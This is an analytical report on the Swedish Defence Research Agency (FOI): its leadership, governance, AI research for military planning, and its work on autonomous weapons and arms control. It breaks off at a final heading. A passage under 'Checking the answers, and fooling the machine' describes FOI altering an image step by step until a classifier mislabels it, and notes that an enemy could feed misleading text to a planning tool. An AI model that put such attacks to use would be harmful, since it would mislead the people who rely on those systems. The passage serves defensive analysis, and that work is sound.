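# The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI): who leads its research on AI and autonomy, and what it has found

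## What FOI is and who directs it

The Swedish Defence Research Agency (Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut, FOI) is a government agency under Sweden's Ministry of Defence. It does research, technology development and analysis for "total defence", the Swedish term for military and civil defence combined. It has its headquarters in Kista, Stockholm, and other sites at Grindsjön, Linköping and Umeå. Artificial intelligence is one of its many fields, which also include radar, sonar, missiles, protection against chemical weapons, and the study of Russia and the Arctic.

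### Origins and size

The government created FOI on 1 January 2001 by merging the National Aeronautical Research Institute (FFA), which had served the Swedish aviation industry since 1940, with the National Defence Research Institute (FOA). FOA dated from 1945 and combined a chemical warfare institute, a wartime collaboration of university physicists and a group experimenting with radar. It soon began studying protection against nuclear weapons and preparing for a possible Swedish bomb. After signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, Sweden wound down the remaining development work and kept only the protective research.

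The merged agency started with about 1,300 employees, and savings reduced that to around 1,000 by 2007. It was still about that size in 2019, with 983 employees and a budget of roughly SEK 1.25 billion. By 2026 it had grown to around 1,800 employees, according to the trade publication Nordic Defence Sector, which cited the government.

Research has nevertheless become a much smaller part of what Sweden spends on defence. According to Statistics Sweden (SCB), research and development made up 9.7 percent of the state budget's defence and crisis preparedness area in 2006, 3.2 percent in 2013 and just under 1.3 percent in 2026. SCB thinks the figures for 2006 to 2008 are probably too high. The share can also fall while spending on research rises, if the rest of the area's budget grows faster. In the government's budget bill for 2026, *Utgiftsområde 6 Försvar och samhällets krisberedskap*, FOI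 has its own appropriation, separate from the one for research and technology development.

FOI has reorganised several times, so an older report may name a division that no longer exists. In 2004 the agency had eight research divisions. By about 2020 it had four: defence analysis; protection against chemical, biological, radioactive and nuclear (CBRN) substances; systems and technology; and command, communications, surveillance and reconnaissance, which included the work on AI. More recently, the directory On Think Tanks has listed defence technology and "weapons, protection and security" among the agency's areas, and a distribution list from September 2025 includes six division heads.

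### The people in charge

A board of up to nine members leads FOI, and the director general is head of the agency. There have been four permanent directors general and one temporary one. Bengt Anderberg, an army officer who had run FOA since 1994, led the merged agency through its first years, until 30 August 2003. Madelene Sandström served from 1 September 2003 to 30 March 2009. While deputy director general of another body, she had been an expert on a government inquiry reviewing FOI, which she left the day she became FOI's director general. Jan-Olof Lind had the longest tenure so far, from 1 April 2009 to 24 January 2019. Anna-Lena Österborg then filled in until 11 August 2019.

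Jens Mattsson has been FOI's director general since 12 August 2019. Nordic Defence Sector reported that the government has extended his appointment to 31 August 2028. The defence minister, Pål Jonson, justified the extension by citing a "historically significant" defence build-up in which FOI has a key role.

In 2026 the government hired Lisa Gustafsson as FOI's new *överdirektör*, or deputy director general, with a start date of 15 October (Regeringskansliet, *Ny överdirektör vid Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut*, 2026). This is the agency's second-ranking post, and she serves as Mattsson's deputy. Since 2024 Gustafsson had headed the Ministry of Defence's division for defence intelligence, security and cyber affairs, and before that she held several leadership roles in the Swedish Military Intelligence and Security Service (Must). The ministry directs part of FOI's research, and the intelligence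 community commissions some of it.

A director of research and development ranks below the two of them. KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, names Katarina Wilhelmsen in that role on a page about its cyber defence centre. The page is undated and probably dates from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of who holds the post at the end of 2026.

Jonson, the minister above them, kept the defence post in the cabinet that Ulf Kristersson presented on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026). Kristersson formed the new minority government with the Centre Party, the Christian Democrats and the Liberals after the election of 13 September and more than two months of failed talks among the opposition parties. The Government Offices, Regeringskansliet (2026), now list Tobias Karlström as minister for civil defence. His predecessor,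 Carl-Oskar Bohlin, signed the ordinance under which FOI currently works.

### How a question becomes a report

The government steers FOI through that ordinance, known as the agency's "instruction", and an annual letter that sets goals, funding and reporting requirements. The instruction in force since 1 January 2025 is Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning med instruktion för Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut* (2024). It gives FOI the general task of doing research, developing methods and technology, and carrying out investigations for total defence. It also allows FOI to do such work in other areas.

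Some of FOI's more specific duties give individual ministries influence over parts of its work. The Ministry of Defence directs FOI's research on security and defence policy more closely and receives continuous reports on it. FOI must also keep that ministry informed about its more important international meetings. FOI helps the Ministry for Foreign Affairs with arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation, and by 30 September each year it must send that ministry a proposal for the direction of the next year's work. FOI also assists the authorities that take part in export control and, on commission from the Defence Materiel Administration (FMV), supports defence exports.

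FOI's arms control duties have narrowed over time. Its first instruction, Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning med instruktion för Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut* (2000), included research "in support of disarmament and international security" without limiting it to any type of weapon. An amendment, Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2007:861) med instruktion för Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut* (2018), had similarly open wording and included non-proliferation. The current instruction limits this research to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and limits FOI's help to the Foreign Ministry to CBRN substances and related space and missile technology. Neither list includes autonomous weapons. FOI can still advise on them, because the instruction also requires it to assist the Ministry of Defence on security and defence policy, and its general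 research task is broad enough. But no arms control paragraph in the instruction covers such advice, and there is no yearly date for planning it with the Foreign Ministry.

FOI's customers choose most of its research topics. According to a government inquiry, FOI-utredningen's *Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut* (2004), about 80 percent of the agency's income came from fees for commissioned work, and these commissions, above all from the Armed Forces and FMV, determined the specific content of the work. Even the direct appropriation came partly with fairly detailed orders. The inquiry found that the annual letter, by contrast, had very little influence on the work because its goals left so much room for interpretation.

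The inquiry approved of the fee system on the whole, and credited the change from appropriations to fees, almost ten years earlier, with improving relevance and quality. But it worried about near-total dependence on fees, because an agency funded by commissions has little money to follow a new field before a customer asks about it. It proposed about SEK 50 million a year in extra appropriations, partly to fund such work. The percentages are more than twenty years old and should not be read as current figures, but the issue remains. In 2025 FOI's management suggested some form of basic funding for the agency's intelligence work, and the current instruction still lets FOI charge fees and set their level.

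The Armed Forces remain the main customer for military research. In *Försvarsforskning*, a 2026 article in the journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, Henrik Friman writes that they order the research and that FOI, the Swedish Defence University and FMV are the main organisations carrying it out. The Armed Forces control a catalogue of research and technology projects in 23 areas. FOI's scientists have some influence over what goes into it, because in practice they have been the ones who pick out academic results and turn them into projects.

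Friman is critical of how well this works. Ordering research requires someone who can turn an operational problem into a question that a scientist can study, and later judge the answer. People in key posts in the Armed Forces rotate every two or three years, which makes that skill hard to keep, while FOI plans its staffing over a longer horizon. The article is an argument rather than a survey, and it relies on earlier accounts by people within the system, but the customer surveys and interviews in the 2004 inquiry are consistent with its criticism. Customers thought well of the quality of FOI's work, but only a few agreed that FOI was good at presenting the usefulness of its results. The inquiry blamed the users as much as FOI for this.

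A project group carries out each commissioned study. FOI's instruction requires the research to meet standards of integrity, relevance and scientific quality. It contains no procedure for checking a report before release, so FOI's management is responsible for organising internal review. A customer who pays for a study has shaped its question, its scope and probably its deadline. The integrity requirement is meant to keep that influence out of the conclusions, though a reader of the finished report can rarely tell how the question was negotiated.

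FOI has to balance publication against secrecy. It has a duty to share its results with those responsible for total defence and with society at large, and it publishes reports in Swedish and English. It is also one of Sweden's defence intelligence agencies, and much of the research that supports intelligence work is too sensitive for open settings. Friman treats this as a standing tension that affects which collaborations are possible and how anyone can validate the results. The open reports on AI therefore show only what FOI was able to publish. If a topic is missing from them, that is poor evidence that nobody at the agency works on it.

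### Findings, positions and policy

A published FOI report lists its authors, and the findings are theirs. This applies to Johan Schubert's research on AI for military planning, Martin Hagström's writing on autonomous weapons and the studies by the agency's influence analysts. An agency position must be signed, in a registered case, by someone with authority to decide for FOI. Government policy requires a separate decision by the government itself. A researcher's idea may well become an agency position and then government policy, but those decisions involve managerial or political judgement as well as scientific judgement.

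FOI's comments on the reform of Swedish intelligence are a good example of an agency position. A government inquiry had proposed a new civilian foreign intelligence service, among other things, and the Ministry of Defence sent the proposals out for comment, as is usual in Sweden. FOI's *Remissvar gällande betänkandet En reformerad underrättelseverksamhet (SOU 2025:78)* (2025) is dated 17 September 2025 and is written throughout in the name of the agency. Lena Nyberg, then deputy director general, approved it after a presentation by an official from the director general's staff. The chief legal officer and the finance director took part in the final handling.

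FOI agreed that intelligence needed reform and that somebody should evaluate the intelligence system as a whole, but it advised against giving FOI the job. Its reason, which the inquiry had also raised, was that FOI is a defence intelligence agency and part of the system under evaluation, so nobody could regard it as independent. FOI deserves some credit for turning down a new responsibility on those grounds. Its place in the system also matters when reading FOI's other work, because in the same document FOI described itself as both a research institute and an intelligence agency, and wanted to keep producing openly available analysis and letting its researchers appear as experts in the media.

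On other points the agency defended its own interests. It wanted the right to task the other intelligence agencies directly, a seat on the committee that would set up the new service, and clearer terms for financing its research. It also called the target date of 1 January 2027 ambitious and warned that the reorganisation would increase risk in an unsettled period. The government went ahead and named Andreas von Beckerath as head of Sweden's foreign intelligence service, evidently the body that the inquiry had proposed, with Annika Brändström as deputy (Regeringskansliet, *Generaldirektör och överdirektör för Sveriges utrikes underrättelsetjänst utsedda*, 28 August 2026).

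One example of government policy is the decision of 9 July 2026 on defence innovation, Försvarsdepartementet's *Uppdrag om stärkt försvarsinnovation och snabb anpassning* (2026), which Jonson signed on the government's behalf. It orders the Armed Forces to set up a single function to connect military units that need a problem solved to companies, incubators and foreign partners, so that new technology reaches the units faster. It also calls for special attention to work with Ukraine. FOI, FMV and the innovation agency Vinnova must supply expertise, for example in testing, developing, verifying and validating technology. The decision does not mention AI or any other particular technology.

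In its defence industry strategy of June 2025, the government planned a permanent cooperation group of the four agencies, and in October it told them to prepare one. The July decision instead puts the Armed Forces in charge and has FOI, FMV and Vinnova assist, each within its existing remit. FOI and Vinnova received larger appropriations in the 2026 budget to pay for the joint function, while the Armed Forces and FMV must fund it from their existing budgets. The four agencies had until 1 November 2026 to deliver a plan, including proposals for connecting test facilities to the work and for regulating the function in the long term.

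## Research on AI for military planning and command

FOI's research on AI for command dates back to the 1980s, when the agency's predecessor was FOA. Its purpose is still largely to help a commander and staff turn incomplete reports into a picture of the situation and compare possible actions before the opponent moves. Even so, Finlan (2023), in *A Fertile Soil for AI?*, judged that Swedish thinking about military AI was still at a very early stage. FOI has recently taken two approaches, with one project searching through thousands of simulated battles for a good plan and another giving officers a language model to plan with.

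### The researchers

Johan Schubert has worked on these problems since he joined FOA in 1987. That date comes from the author note in Bergsten and Schubert's *Beslutstödssystemet Dezzy*, a paper on an early decision-support system. KTH, where he is an associate professor, lists him as FOI's research director of artificial intelligence, in the Division of Cyber Defence and C2 (command and control) Technology. A research director at FOI is a senior scientist responsible for a field. The KTH page is undated, but it lists 37 years of research experience, which suggests it was written around 2024. He was still publishing from FOI in November 2025.

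Schubert specialises in information fusion, which means combining uncertain and partly conflicting reports. Much of his work uses belief functions, a mathematical way of weighing evidence that can represent ignorance as well as doubt. From 2010 to 2017 he represented Sweden in two NATO groups on "data farming", in which researchers run a simulation many times with different inputs to see which ones determine the outcome.

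Linus Luotsinen describes himself on his undated personal web page as a scientist at FOI in Stockholm. He received his doctorate from the University of Central Florida in 2007. In 2015, he, Schubert and six others published a paper on using simulation to evaluate operational plans.

Joel Brynielsson has been a research director at FOI since 2008, according to KTH, where he is also an associate professor. He wrote about game theory in command and control in 2004 and has since worked on web mining, cyber security and decision-making under uncertainty. He has also lectured on AI security for FOI.

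### Searching for a battle plan

In *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025) describe software that would advise a mechanised battalion during combat. Their test case is an attack across Rådmansö, near Norrtälje. Sixteen enemy platoons, thirteen of armoured infantry and three of tanks, advance along fixed routes through fourteen areas called boxes. The defender has up to sixteen platoons and must decide which box to send each to. With all sixteen, there are 14¹⁶ (about 2.2 × 10¹⁸) possible placements, far too many to simulate.

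The program therefore starts with 256 placements spread evenly over the possibilities and tries to improve on them. In 40 percent of cases, it takes one of the better placements and moves a single platoon, preferably to a nearby box. In the rest, it uses a genetic algorithm, which usually mixes two good placements by taking each platoon's box from one or the other. The program tests each new placement in a simulated battle, adds it to the 256, and drops the worst one. For ten platoons, the search needs to simulate about 4,500 placements out of up to 289 billion.

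Losses in the simulated battles come from tables used at the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth, which depend on the ratio of forces and the kind of attack and defence. A platoon that falls to 30 percent of its original combat value is out. When the battle is over, the program gives the placement a score, and lower is better:

X = R + 0.2 (B₀ − B) − 0.1 (R₀ − R)

R₀ and R are the enemy's combat value before and after the battle, and B₀ and B are the defender's. The first term, the enemy force that breaks through, has the most weight, followed by the defender's losses and then the enemy's. Since the starting values are the same for every placement, the researchers drop them and rank the placements by 1.1R − 0.2B.

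They count a score below zero as a win for the defender. This slightly favours the defender, because the simplified formula also gives a negative score when some of the enemy force gets through, if that force's remaining combat value is less than about 18 percent of the defender's.

In the simulation, seven platoons were barely enough to stop the sixteen enemy platoons. The researchers sorted the seven-platoon placements into 51 groups of similar placements, and only two groups contained a winning one. The best plan sent one infantry platoon forward to delay the enemy and put five in the box where the decisive battle took place. With ten platoons, winning placements were much easier to find, and a full search took about seven and a half minutes on twelve processor cores.

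The paper supports the claim that a search of this kind can finish quickly enough to be useful during some operations. It is not evidence that seven platoons can stop sixteen on Rådmansö, because the simulated enemy keeps to its routes however the battle goes elsewhere, and the simulation ignores terrain and weather. A real opponent who met five platoons in one box would probably try to go around them.

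The grouping also gives commanders a choice of plans. If they saw only the top-ranked plan, they could only accept or reject it, and Schubert and colleagues worry that some would end up ignoring the system. The researchers therefore show the best plan from each of several groups. They have not yet tested this with commanders, and they list the interaction between system and decision-maker among the open questions. The US Army has gone further in testing with users, and in July 2026 was trying out planning software called COA-GPT with soldiers at Fort Irwin in California, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

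### A language model for planning under time pressure

FOI has shown its language model to officers. On commission from the Armed Forces, the agency adapted a model to *Planering under tidspress* (PUT, "planning under time pressure"), a Swedish method for staffs that have to plan quickly. Such methods give everyone on the staff the same checklist. The staff try to reach a workable preliminary plan early and then test it, without first comparing several complete plans at length.

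Nordic Defence Sector reports that FOI tested the tool in two studies with 71 participants in all. The first took place at the specialist officer training programme in Halmstad and the second during the Army Tactical Course at the Combat Arms School (Markstridsskolan) in Skövde. The researchers surveyed and observed the participants and held focus group interviews.

Many of the officers had high expectations of the tool, and it met some of those expectations. It was most useful for quickly searching and summarising long texts such as orders, manuals and regulations. Several participants also liked using it as a sounding board. This second use may matter more than it seems to, because fast planning methods are known to offer little protection against groupthink or fixing on the first idea.

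Participants found it hard to write prompts that produced good answers, and many thought that verifying the answers took too long. They also found the tool poor at analysing maps and interpreting images. Zackarias Alenljung, a research engineer at FOI, concluded that future tools need to be part of a digital command system that receives data from battlefield sensors.

In Militär Debatt's *Loopen bakom OODA* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Erik Bengtsson and Major Kenny Grip complain that officers spend much of their time looking for documents, updating slides, copying changes into orders by hand and moving information between systems with different security levels. Officers would understandably welcome help with text, but a language model's summary saves time only if writing the prompt and checking the result take less time than reading the original, which may not be the case for a two-page order.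 Summaries should save more time as the amount of text grows, which would explain FOI's conclusion that language models can already support tactical planning, especially at higher levels of command. Both tests took place on training courses, however, so the claim about higher levels looks more like a reasonable inference than something the researchers observed.

The two studies can show what officers thought of the tool and how they used it, but not whether it led to better plans. A participant may feel well supported by a fluent summary that omits a crucial paragraph, and high expectations can bias survey answers. To test whether the tool improves plans, FOI would need to give comparable staffs the same task, some with the tool and some without, and have assessors grade the results without knowing which staffs had used it.

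*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's staff college. A conventional staff of fourteen students and a team of two students with AI agents each did a mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what its task involves. The experiment tests whether a very small team with AI can replace a large one without it, which matters to commanders. It isolates the effect of the AI less well, because the teams also differed in size.

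The Swedish Defence University (2025) also tested AI in an operational planning exercise, with results broadly similar to FOI's. It reported more creativity, better decision support and less mental workload. Peter Bovet Emanuel, a lieutenant colonel who wrote his doctoral thesis on AI in military decisions, said users need some technical understanding and must be willing to divide the team's work differently. FOI also stresses training, and describes such tools as a complement to the planning process, not a substitute for human decisions.

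FOI used commercial language models in the study, and the researchers warn of risks to confidentiality and data security. A military staff that pastes an order into an outside company's service may be disclosing it, yet the most useful function, summarising orders, requires secret text. One remedy is to run a commercial model inside a protected system. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists American projects, including the hosting of Anthropic's Claude in a cloud for classified material since November 2024. A similar arrangement in Sweden would reduce the risk of leaks but could leave a military staff dependent on a foreign supplier.

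### Checking the answers, and fooling the machine

FOI had already encountered the difficulty of checking an AI system's answers in earlier work on neural networks. In a report on "explainable AI", meaning techniques that show a person why a system produced a certain result, its researchers gave several reasons why armed forces would want explanations. Users need to understand correctly how their system behaves, developers need to find faults before anyone deploys it, and somebody has to make sure that it follows the law. Specialists might also learn new tactics from it. According to the abstract in We Count's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers concluded that the existing techniques were mainly useful to developers looking for bugs, and that it was still unclear whether they also helped users.

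The field has grown a great deal since then, and *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes a recent boom. The officers in the PUT studies still had the user's half of the problem. A language model will readily explain its answer in plain language, but the officer then has to check the explanation as well as the answer.

Deliberate deception is a harder problem than ordinary error. In *AI Security and Insecurity*, a talk for FOI, Brynielsson (2019) showed how FOI had fooled a well-known image classifier the year before. The researchers took a picture that the classifier correctly labelled a minivan and altered it in small steps until, after fifteen steps, the classifier labelled it a Siberian husky. They could get the same label by altering random noise in the same way. Brynielsson cited similar work by others with physical objects, sound and text. He suggested transparency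 as one defence, because a person who can see what the system based its answer on has some chance of noticing that the grounds are absurd.

Later research suggested that the threat was less general. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from military AI. They found many of these attacks infeasible because the attacker has to know too much about the system and has no practical way to deliver the attack. FOI's researchers did not face these obstacles in their demonstration because they had direct access to the network and the picture. But the RAND result concerns hidden objects and does not easily apply to a planning tool that reads documents, where an enemy may only need to get a misleading text into the material.

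### Multimodal models and moral decisions

Multimodal models, which combine inputs such as text, images and sound, could help with the PUT tool's trouble with maps. FOI's *Introduction to Multimodal Models* gives an overview of them. Edward Tjörnhammar, an FOI researcher who co-wrote the report, says such a model can, for example, connect a picture of a tank with a written description of one. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the report covers uses such as analysing satellite images, battlefield sounds and geographical position, and includes warnings about misuse.

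Tjörnhammar was more cautious about robots. A robot crossing unknown ground on a battlefield has to understand the terrain before it can make its own decisions. A multimodal model might make this possible, but he considered the models of the time too large and resource-intensive. Because that judgement depends on hardware and model size, it may already be out of date.

His ethical argument should stay relevant longer. In IT-Branschen's *Ethical challenge with multimodal AI for military use*, he argues that humans make fewer of the moral decisions as more of the military decision chain becomes autonomous. He mentions Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used to produce target lists in Gaza, but notes that outsiders don't know whether they use multimodal models. He also imagines a future in which a social media post triggers a missile attack on a home.

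Humans arguably still decide, only earlier. An officer who orders a system to attack any tank that enters a certain valley before midnight has made a moral choice and can answer for it. Tjörnhammar is still right about the number of decisions, because this one choice covers every tank that arrives. It also removes human judgement about each particular case. A gunner might see that the crew is climbing out to surrender, or that a family is sheltering behind the vehicle, and hold fire. The officer can write exceptions for both situations, but has to think of them in advance.

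It also matters whether the machine applies the rule as the officer meant it. A timer will stop the attack at midnight, as ordered. With a neural network, the word "tank" in the order means whatever the network has learned to label as a tank, so the officer is responsible for a rule that the developers partly wrote. The network's label can be far from what a person sees, as with the minivan that was classified as a husky.

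FOI's planning software, which controls no weapon, ranks plans by a score. The researchers chose the score's weights of 0.2 and 0.1, which determine how much of a battalion it is worth losing to prevent a breakthrough. The formula has no term for civilians. A commander who accepts the top-ranked plan also accepts this trade-off, perhaps without knowing it. Offering several groups of plans gives the commander back some of the choice, although the same score ranks them all.

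Tjörnhammar's argument is weaker if it assumes that a person in the chain really decides. The Centre for Military Studies' *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (2025), a Danish report that uses Gospel and Lavender as case studies, lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, among the pitfalls. Someone who approves a long list of targets in a hurry may exercise very little judgement. A decision made earlier can also be the better one, since a rule that a staff has drawn up calmly, with legal advice, could spare people whom a frightened soldier would have shot. So a human who sets the rules beforehand can make the moral decision where the situation is predictable and the machine reliable, as with a system that only shoots down incoming missiles at sea. Tjörnhammar's worry seems justified in a town full of civilians, where the morally important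 details are often ones that nobody foresaw.

### Unmanned systems in the field

FOI has also studied the use of drones and other remotely controlled vehicles in ground combat in Ukraine. According to Nordic Defence Sector, its researchers found that even technically simple systems can be highly effective if units adapt their methods and tactics to them, and that new designs enter use within weeks. These findings also matter for command. Bengtsson and Grip start from the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), the standard military model of a decision cycle, and argue that it depends on a second loop, in which an armed force develops, secures and introduces new software. In their view, the speed of both loops sets the tempo of operations. Even a fast planning tool will therefore not help much if it takes years to reach the staffs.

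Sweden has also tested ground robots with Norway. Forskning.no's *Disse robotene skal bryte gjennom fiendens linjer* (September 2026) describes the largest test of unmanned military vehicles in Norway so far. The vehicles, supported by surveillance and attack drones, had to break through enemy lines and get the last of them, a remotely controlled Swedish lorry, through. Researchers from FFI, Norway's counterpart to FOI, played the enemy and dropped tennis balls from their drones instead of grenades.

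FFI, which produced the article, names the Norwegian Army's Combat Lab and the Swedish Army as participants. There is no good evidence that FOI took part. The purpose was to test technology, not tactics. Operators at a command post steered all the vehicles and drones remotely, at one point controlling eight ground vehicles at once.

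## Autonomous weapons and arms control

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols restrict or ban particular kinds of weapon. FOI's researchers have advised the Swedish side on the technology, and its best-known researcher on the subject is wary of any rule that depends on defining the technology.

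### Responsibility instead of definitions

Martin Hagström led research on autonomous systems at FOI in 2016, when he wrote about the subject for the Swedish site Mänsklig säkerhet. By April 2018 he was deputy research director and managed the Armed Forces' weapons research programme, according to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018).

In the article, Hagström argues that nobody can draw a technical line between "automatic" and "autonomous" systems. People tend to call a single function automatic and a combination of several autonomous, so "autonomous" mostly reflects how complicated the machine seems to them. He thinks it is nearly impossible to write a definition of LAWS that excludes today's missiles. He also objects to saying that machines decide, reason or judge, because what people call a machine's decision is the result of a calculation on a simplified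 model of the world. In Geneva in 2018, he called "AI", "autonomy" and "automation" buzzwords that mean nothing to an engineer.

An engineer can describe a system's "design space", the range of situations for which its model holds. Ahlström gives the example of a car's adaptive cruise control in *Dödliga autonoma vapensystem* (2020), a report to the foreign ministry. The cruise control uses a model of how speed, the distance to the car in front, braking and throttle depend on one another, and its behaviour is unpredictable in situations the model does not cover. A missile's target seeker is also unpredictable outside its design space, so armed forces write detailed rules on when a crew may fire the missile.

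Hagström therefore wants the debate to be about responsibility for use. Hundreds or thousands of people may write a weapon's code over many years, so nobody can hold one programmer to account afterwards. People have to agree in advance on how the system should work and where it may be used. The commander who orders an attack must then assess the risks and is legally responsible for the effects. Users have to understand more as weapons become more complex.

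His complaint about language gained support in 2018, when the CCW states agreed on guiding principles, one of which is not to describe these technologies as if they were human. His argument about definitions is weaker as an argument against regulation. Laws often draw a line across a continuum, as a speed limit does, and a somewhat arbitrary line can still be useful.

The appeal to responsibility also leaves open how much uncertainty is too much. A commander can take responsibility for an attack only if its consequences are reasonably foreseeable, and Hagström accepted in 2018 that perfect predictability is impossible. He partly answered the question in the section on technology that he wrote for Walder, Ahlström, Andersson and colleagues' *Ett effektivt förbud mot dödliga autonoma vapensystem* (2021), where he calls predictability a property that regulation can demand. The demands would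 cover the software and interface, the organisation, the operators' training, and the time, area and kind of combat in which the weapon may operate. None of this requires a definition of autonomy, and much of it resembles what supporters of a treaty want.

### The case for a ban

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013, wants a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control". Musco Eklund (2020) sets out its reasoning in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The campaign holds that nobody should let a machine decide to take a life, and that such weapons could not comply with humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. That law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from military targets, and to refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared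 with the military advantage. Other supporters of new rules add that governments may resort to force more readily when they risk fewer of their own soldiers.

Musco Eklund points out that the campaign's legal argument is flawed because the law binds people and does not require the weapon itself to weigh civilian harm. The United States also reads the law this way and concludes that a commander can make the necessary assessments before activating a weapon that then finds its own targets.

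Existing weapons also pose a problem for the campaign's idea of meaningful human control. BONUS, a Franco-Swedish artillery shell, releases two submunitions over a target area. Each searches for an object that matches a stored profile, fires if it finds one and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can recall the weapon once it is fired. The campaign does not consider human control meaningful if it is "only applied during initial deployment", as it is with BONUS. Yet the weapon has caused little controversy, because the gunners choose the area, the type of target and the moment of firing.

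BONUS is an easy case compared with Israel's Harpy, which can patrol an area for hours in search of enemy radar stations. A great deal can change on the ground in that time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the assumptions behind an attack must remain valid until the weapon strikes. A judgement made before launch may meet this requirement for a shell that flies for a minute, but probably not for a weapon that searches a town for hours.

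Ahlström compares autonomous weapons with early artillery, which people once condemned for shooting blindly but came to accept after armies developed methods for locating targets and predicting effects. The comparison is a good argument for careful rules of use, but it is less reassuring about weapons that search for targets, because an ordinary shell does not select its target. The campaign's case is strongest against weapons that search for people for long periods where civilians live, and a narrower ban could cover those without banning BONUS.

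### What meaningful human control requires

Amanda Musco Eklund wrote her report, FOI-R--4928--SE, as a master's project in law. Hagström and two FOI colleagues, Jessica Appelgren and Tam Beran, supervised it together with Per Bergling of Umeå University, and the Armed Forces were the customer. She compared what states and organisations meant by meaningful human control up to November 2019, and found seven recurring elements:

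- control of the context, through limits on the task, the targets, the area and the duration
- understanding of the weapon, including what it may identify as a target
- understanding of the environment, such as whether civilians are present
- predictability (knowing what the weapon will do) and reliability (how rarely it fails)
- human supervision and the ability to intervene
- accountability
- ethical considerations, above all human dignity

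The participants agreed on the headings but disagreed about their content. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents much of the developing world, wanted direct human control "at all times", while the ICRC asked for sufficient time to intervene. Sweden objected to the stricter wording because it would rule out accepted weapons that nobody can stop after launch. The participants also disagreed about what people should control. The British organisation Article 36 insisted on control over each attack, but others could mean control over the weapon, its effects or the use of force in general.

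Most of the Geneva debate concerns humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict. Musco Eklund also considers human rights law, which applies at all times, and bases her analysis on the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Outside lawful acts of war, a state may use lethal force only when absolutely necessary for a purpose such as defending someone from violence. No judgment yet deals with autonomous weapons, so she reasons from cases about other weapons and warns that the parallels are imperfect.

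In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, soldiers shot suspected IRA members who they wrongly believed were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest but found a violation in the planning and control of the operation. A machine has no honest belief, and an operator's belief at launch may be outdated by the time the weapon fires. Musco Eklund infers that the Court would probably demand more of the planning for an autonomous weapon. *Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey* concerned a minefield on land where villagers grazed animals. The Court found that two rows of barbed wire, warning signs and information to the villagers were not enough, because children could still get in.

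She derives further elements from such cases. National rules must regulate the weapon's use. People must be able to assess whether force is necessary and proportionate, and which body of law applies. The state must also be able to investigate a death, which is difficult if nobody can reconstruct why a machine-learning system fired.

She concludes that the concept is still too poorly defined to be the basis of any regulation, though its elements are useful for further discussion. Her comparison supports the claim that the concept was poorly defined in 2019 well, but a vague concept can still be used in regulation. The proportionality rule in humanitarian law also requires commanders to weigh things that have no common measure, and armed forces apply it anyway. A ban needs a more precise definition than a general duty does, because states have to know which weapons to give up.

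### A drone test as an illustration

In a Swedish drone test in January 2026, onboard AI chose a target and struck it within limits that people had set. The test illustrates Musco Eklund's elements, but it has no known link to FOI.

The limits are a form of context control. Their effectiveness depends on whether they restrict the area, time and type of target, and on whether anyone has kept other people out. Keeping people out is far easier in a test than at the front. The operator also needs to know what the onboard AI classifies as a target, including harmless objects that look similar, and whether the scene has changed since launch.

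A single successful strike is weak evidence that a drone is reliable, because a drone that picked the wrong target one time in twenty would still pass a single trial 95 percent of the time. Accountability requires a record of who set the limits and who ordered the flight. The ethical question is far more serious if the intended target is a person rather than a vehicle.

If nobody could stop the drone after launch, the campaign would say it was not under meaningful human control. Sweden's 2018 position would allow the opposite answer, because it held that people can exercise such control before launch. The two sides could therefore disagree about human control even if they agreed on every fact about the test, which is the difficulty Musco Eklund identified.

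### Sweden's legal review of new weapons

Sweden would have to review such a drone before its military could adopt it. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Each state decides how to do this. In Sweden, the reviewer is a small public authority under the Ministry of Defence, Delegationen för folkrättslig granskning av vapenprojekt, which has existed in some form since 1974.

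According to Walder and colleagues, the Armed Forces, FMV and FOI must notify the authority as soon as possible of any project to study, develop, buy or modify a weapon. The authority has at most eight members, who are experts in law, technology, medicine and the use of weapons. If a project does not meet the requirements, the authority calls for a change of design, limits on use, a different method or a different weapon. In 2021 its members came from the two ministries and the three agencies that must notify it, so FOI supplied expertise to a body that also reviewed FOI's own projects. This gives the reviewers technical knowledge but makes them somewhat less independent of the projects.

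Hagström's idea of design space suits such a review, because reviewers can ask where the weapon has been shown to work and restrict its use to those conditions. He has urged extensive testing and competent operators. But an ICRC legal adviser at the same 2018 event complained that few states had any review protocol. A software update can also change how an approved weapon behaves, so Walder's group wanted a new review whenever an update could affect a function the authority had already examined.

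### From working groups to Swedish policy

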